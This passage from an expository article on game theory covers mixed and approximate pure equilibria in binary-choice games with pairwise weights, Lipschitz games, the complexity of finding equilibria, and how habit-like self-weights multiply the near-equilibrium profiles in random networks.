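When noise is high, Ann's bias makes her go more often. As the noise falls, this effect disappears and the solution approaches the mixed equilibrium. Ben keeps randomising because his expected field shrinks as fast as the noise does. β times his expected field approaches −0.55, and tanh(−0.55) is about −0.5.

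The same thing happens in any game. If we take one solution for each of β = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they all lie in the same cube, so some subsequence converges. If player i's expected field is positive at the limit, β times the field grows without bound and m_i approaches 1. If it is negative, m_i approaches −1. If it is zero, any m_i is a best response. The limit is therefore a mixed equilibrium, which proves Nash's theorem for these games. If the game has no pure equilibrium, at least one player randomizes at this limit.

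The limit may be mixed even when pure equilibria exist. In the large population of conformists without biases, m = 0 solves the equation at every noise level, so it is also a limit. However, every strict pure equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of solutions. If all the averages are very close to a strict equilibrium, each player's expected field has the same sign as the player's equilibrium choice and is not close to zero. For large β, the equations therefore map a small region around the equilibrium into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a solution in that region.

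A quantal response equilibrium can still be a poor prediction. In the random games of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, when the two weights in a pair are negatively correlated and the number of players is infinite, the only such equilibrium at any noise level is for every player to toss a coin. Their simulated players generally didn't do this. When the weights were mostly antisymmetric, play went in cycles, and the players' average payoff was above the zero that coin tossing would have given them. They learned to randomise only when the weights were almost exactly antisymmetric and their memories were long.

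### Approximate pure equilibria

In a mixed equilibrium, no one can raise their expected payoff by switching strategies, but players may regret their choices afterwards, as one player always does in matching pennies. These regrets can be much smaller in a large population, where random influences tend to cancel out.

Suppose we replace Ann with ten people like her and Ben with ten people like him. Each Ann responds to the average choice of the Bens, and each Ben to the average choice of the Anns, so the weights are 1/10 and −1/10. The Anns' field is zero only if exactly a quarter of the Bens go, which is impossible with ten Bens, so all the Anns would have to make the same choice in a pure equilibrium. But then the Bens would all do the opposite, which would make the Anns want to switch.

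But if five Anns and three Bens go, the Bens are indifferent and the Anns' field is 0.1. The five Anns at home could each gain 0.2 by going, and no one else could gain anything. A game with 1,002 people of each type still has no pure equilibrium, but the largest gain from switching can be as low as 0.002.

An approximate equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than a stated amount by switching. A mixed equilibrium can help us find one. Let V be the largest value of Σ_j J_ij² for any player. **Some pure profile leaves no player able to gain more than 2t, for any t above √(2V log(2N)).**

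To prove this, start with a mixed equilibrium and draw each player's choice independently, using that player's equilibrium probabilities. Player i's actual field f_i then varies around the expected field E_i. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent bounded terms strays far from its average. Here the term J_ij s_j has a range of 2|J_ij|, so the chance that f_i differs from E_i by t or more is at most

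2 exp(−t² / (2 Σ_j J_ij²)) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2V)).

The chance that at least one player's field is more than t from its expected value is at most the sum of the N individual chances, or 2N exp(−t²/(2V)). This is below 1 when t is above √(2V log(2N)), so there is at least one possible draw in which every field is within t of its expected value.

In that draw, any player with a positive expected field has chosen +1 and has an actual field above −t. Any player with a negative expected field has chosen −1 and has an actual field below t. Any player with an expected field of zero has an actual field between −t and t. So s_i f_i is above −t for everyone, and switching would raise a player's payoff by −2s_i f_i, which is less than 2t.

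The table gives the value of 2t at the threshold when everyone influences everyone else with equally large weights, whatever their signs.

| Players | Weights of size 1/N | Weights of size 1/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 7.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 10.8 |

With weights of size 1/N, the others' combined influence is at most about 1, so without biases a player could gain up to 2 by switching. A guarantee of 0.25 with 1,000 players is useful by comparison, and it improves with more players.

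With weights of size 1/√N, the guarantee gets worse as the game grows. It is also no better than choosing everyone's action by tossing a coin. If 1,000 players without biases choose that way, the most any of them could gain by switching is typically about 6.5, which is below the guaranteed limit of 7.8.

In a sparser network, the guarantee depends on how many others influence each player. If each of 1,000 players responds to 100 others with weights of size 1/100, V is 1/100 and the guarantee is 0.78. If each responds to only ten others with weights of size 1/10, the guarantee is 2.5, which is more than a player without a bias could gain.

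### Lipschitz games

The argument also works for payoffs that aren't sums over pairs. *Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) considers games with N players and up to k options each, where one opponent's switch changes a player's payoff by at most δ. It proves that these games have a pure profile where no player can gain more than δ√(8N log(2kN)) by switching. In a binary-choice game with pairwise interactions, δ is twice the largest weight. For 1,000 players and weights of size 1/N, this bound is 0.52. The bound of 0.25 is tighter because it uses the formula for the field directly.

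Azrieli and Shmaya also showed that no theorem of this generality can guarantee small gains when the weights are of order 1/√N. Their example has two groups of k players, and each player plays matching pennies against everyone in the other group. Each player must use one side of the coin in all their games, and random signs determine who wants to match in each pair. They cap the payoffs at −1 and 1, but the proof also works without the cap, which makes the game an antisymmetric pairwise game without biases.

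Azrieli and Shmaya prove that when the weights have size 1/√k and k is large, some pattern of signs guarantees that, whatever the first group chooses, more than a third of the players in the second group have fields larger than 1/20 in absolute value. For any fixed set of choices by the first group, the probability that random signs fail to achieve this is below 1/2^k. The first group has only 2^k possible sets of choices, so the probability that random signs fail for at least one of them is below 1, and some pattern therefore works for all of them.

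Suppose that in some profile no one could gain more than 1/60 by switching. Every payoff would then be at least −1/120. More than a third of the second group would have payoffs above 1/20, so the group's total payoff would be above k/90. Payoffs in an antisymmetric game without biases sum to zero, so the first group's total would be below −k/90. Someone in that group would then have a payoff below −1/90 and could gain more than 1/45 by switching, which contradicts the assumption. So in every profile of this game, someone can gain more than 1/60, however many players there are.

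The bound on what a player can gain by switching is much smaller if players care only about how many others choose each option. Azrieli and Shmaya show that a game with two options then has a pure profile in which no one can gain more than 4δ, regardless of the number of players. This covers a population of conformists and rebels who all respond to everyone else with weights of the same size. For N = 1,000 players and weights of size 1/√N, the bound is about 0.25 instead of 7.8.

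### Finding an approximate equilibrium

Given a mixed equilibrium, a few random draws from it are usually enough to find pure choices that leave no player much to gain by switching. For 1,000 players with weights of size 1/N, each draw succeeds with probability at least one half if we allow gains of up to 0.26 instead of 0.25. Goldberg and Katzman also give a deterministic method, which fixes the players' choices one at a time, each time picking the option that limits the growth in the sum of squared fields. Any players who could still gain a lot then switch simultaneously. This method's guarantee is weaker, with a largest gain of order δN^(2/3) instead of δ√(N log N).

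Finding the mixed equilibrium is the hard part. Goldberg and Katzman proved that, for some fixed allowed gain, finding an approximate pure equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in pairwise games with two options, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is of order N^(−3/4). Their proof replaces each player with a crowd, as in the example with the Anns and Bens. The share of the crowd that chooses +1 represents the original player's probability of choosing +1. An approximate pure equilibrium among the crowds therefore gives an approximate mixed equilibrium of the original game, which is already hard to find.

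In a potential game, players can find a pure equilibrium by making profitable switches. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) notes that there is no similarly obvious approach for Lipschitz games.

### Habits and switching costs

People may also stay put because switching is costly or because they are used to what they do. We can represent this by giving each player a positive self-weight J_ii = d. A self-weight can't affect a one-off choice, but here it rewards player i for repeating their previous choice. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this habit formation. The sign equations become

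s_i = sign(f_i + d s_i),

where f_i still contains only the bias and the others' influence. Apart from ties, the equation holds when s_i f_i is above −d. Switching would gain the player −2s_i f_i, which is then less than 2d. **A solution of the sign equations with self-weight d is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with a possible gain of at most 2d.** Conversely, any profile in which every possible gain is below 2d solves the equations. A self-weight of d has the same effect as a switching cost of 2d.

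In matching pennies with weights of 1 and −1 and no biases, the loser can always gain 2 by switching, so no profile is a solution until d reaches 1. Above 1, all four are. With ten Anns and ten Bens, any d above 0.1 keeps the profile with five Anns and three Bens in place.

In random games, even a small self-weight has a large effect. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, studied networks with independent, normally distributed weights of variance 1/N, no biases and the same self-weight for everyone. The expected number of solutions follows from the earlier calculation for independent weights, except that s_i f_i now only has to be above −d. In a large network this happens with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the normal distribution function, instead of 1/2, so the expected number is

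[2Φ(d)]^N.

For any positive d, this grows exponentially with N. Scardecchia obtained the same growth rate using the replica method from spin-glass physics and found that it applies to typical large networks, not just to the average.

| Self-weight d | Largest possible gain | Expected number of solutions, 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10^14 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 × 10^22 |

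At least half of these random games have no exact pure equilibrium, but typical large ones have exponentially many profiles in which no player can gain more than 0.2 by switching. Their individual weights are of order 1/√N, the size at which the rounding argument gives no useful guarantee. Azrieli and Shmaya's example is therefore a worst case, and typical large games with independent random weights have profiles much closer to equilibrium.

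Players may still be unable to find these solutions. Scardecchia tested a simple rule in which players update one at a time, and an algorithm, focusing belief propagation, that searches for regions where many solutions lie close together. For d below about 0.1, solutions are isolated or in tiny, widely separated clusters, and neither method found any. Above that value, large dense clusters appear, and the algorithm found solutions there, but the simple rule still failed. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, review the role of such rare, dense regions in other hard search problems.

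The simple rule began to work only at a higher self-weight. This threshold rises slowly with network size and is about 0.75 for 10,000 players. Badalotti, Baldassi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical learning in deep asymmetric recurrent neural networks*, report that a few positive links between groups of units can have the same effect as self-weights. They also find that simple updating can reach exponentially many solutions, though these are a small minority of all solutions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that self-weights made their learning players settle more often, especially when they had long memories.

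However, a self-weight of 0.75 represents a strong habit. Players then ignore gains of up to 1.5, while the payoffs of the two options differ by only about 1.6 on average in a randomly chosen profile.
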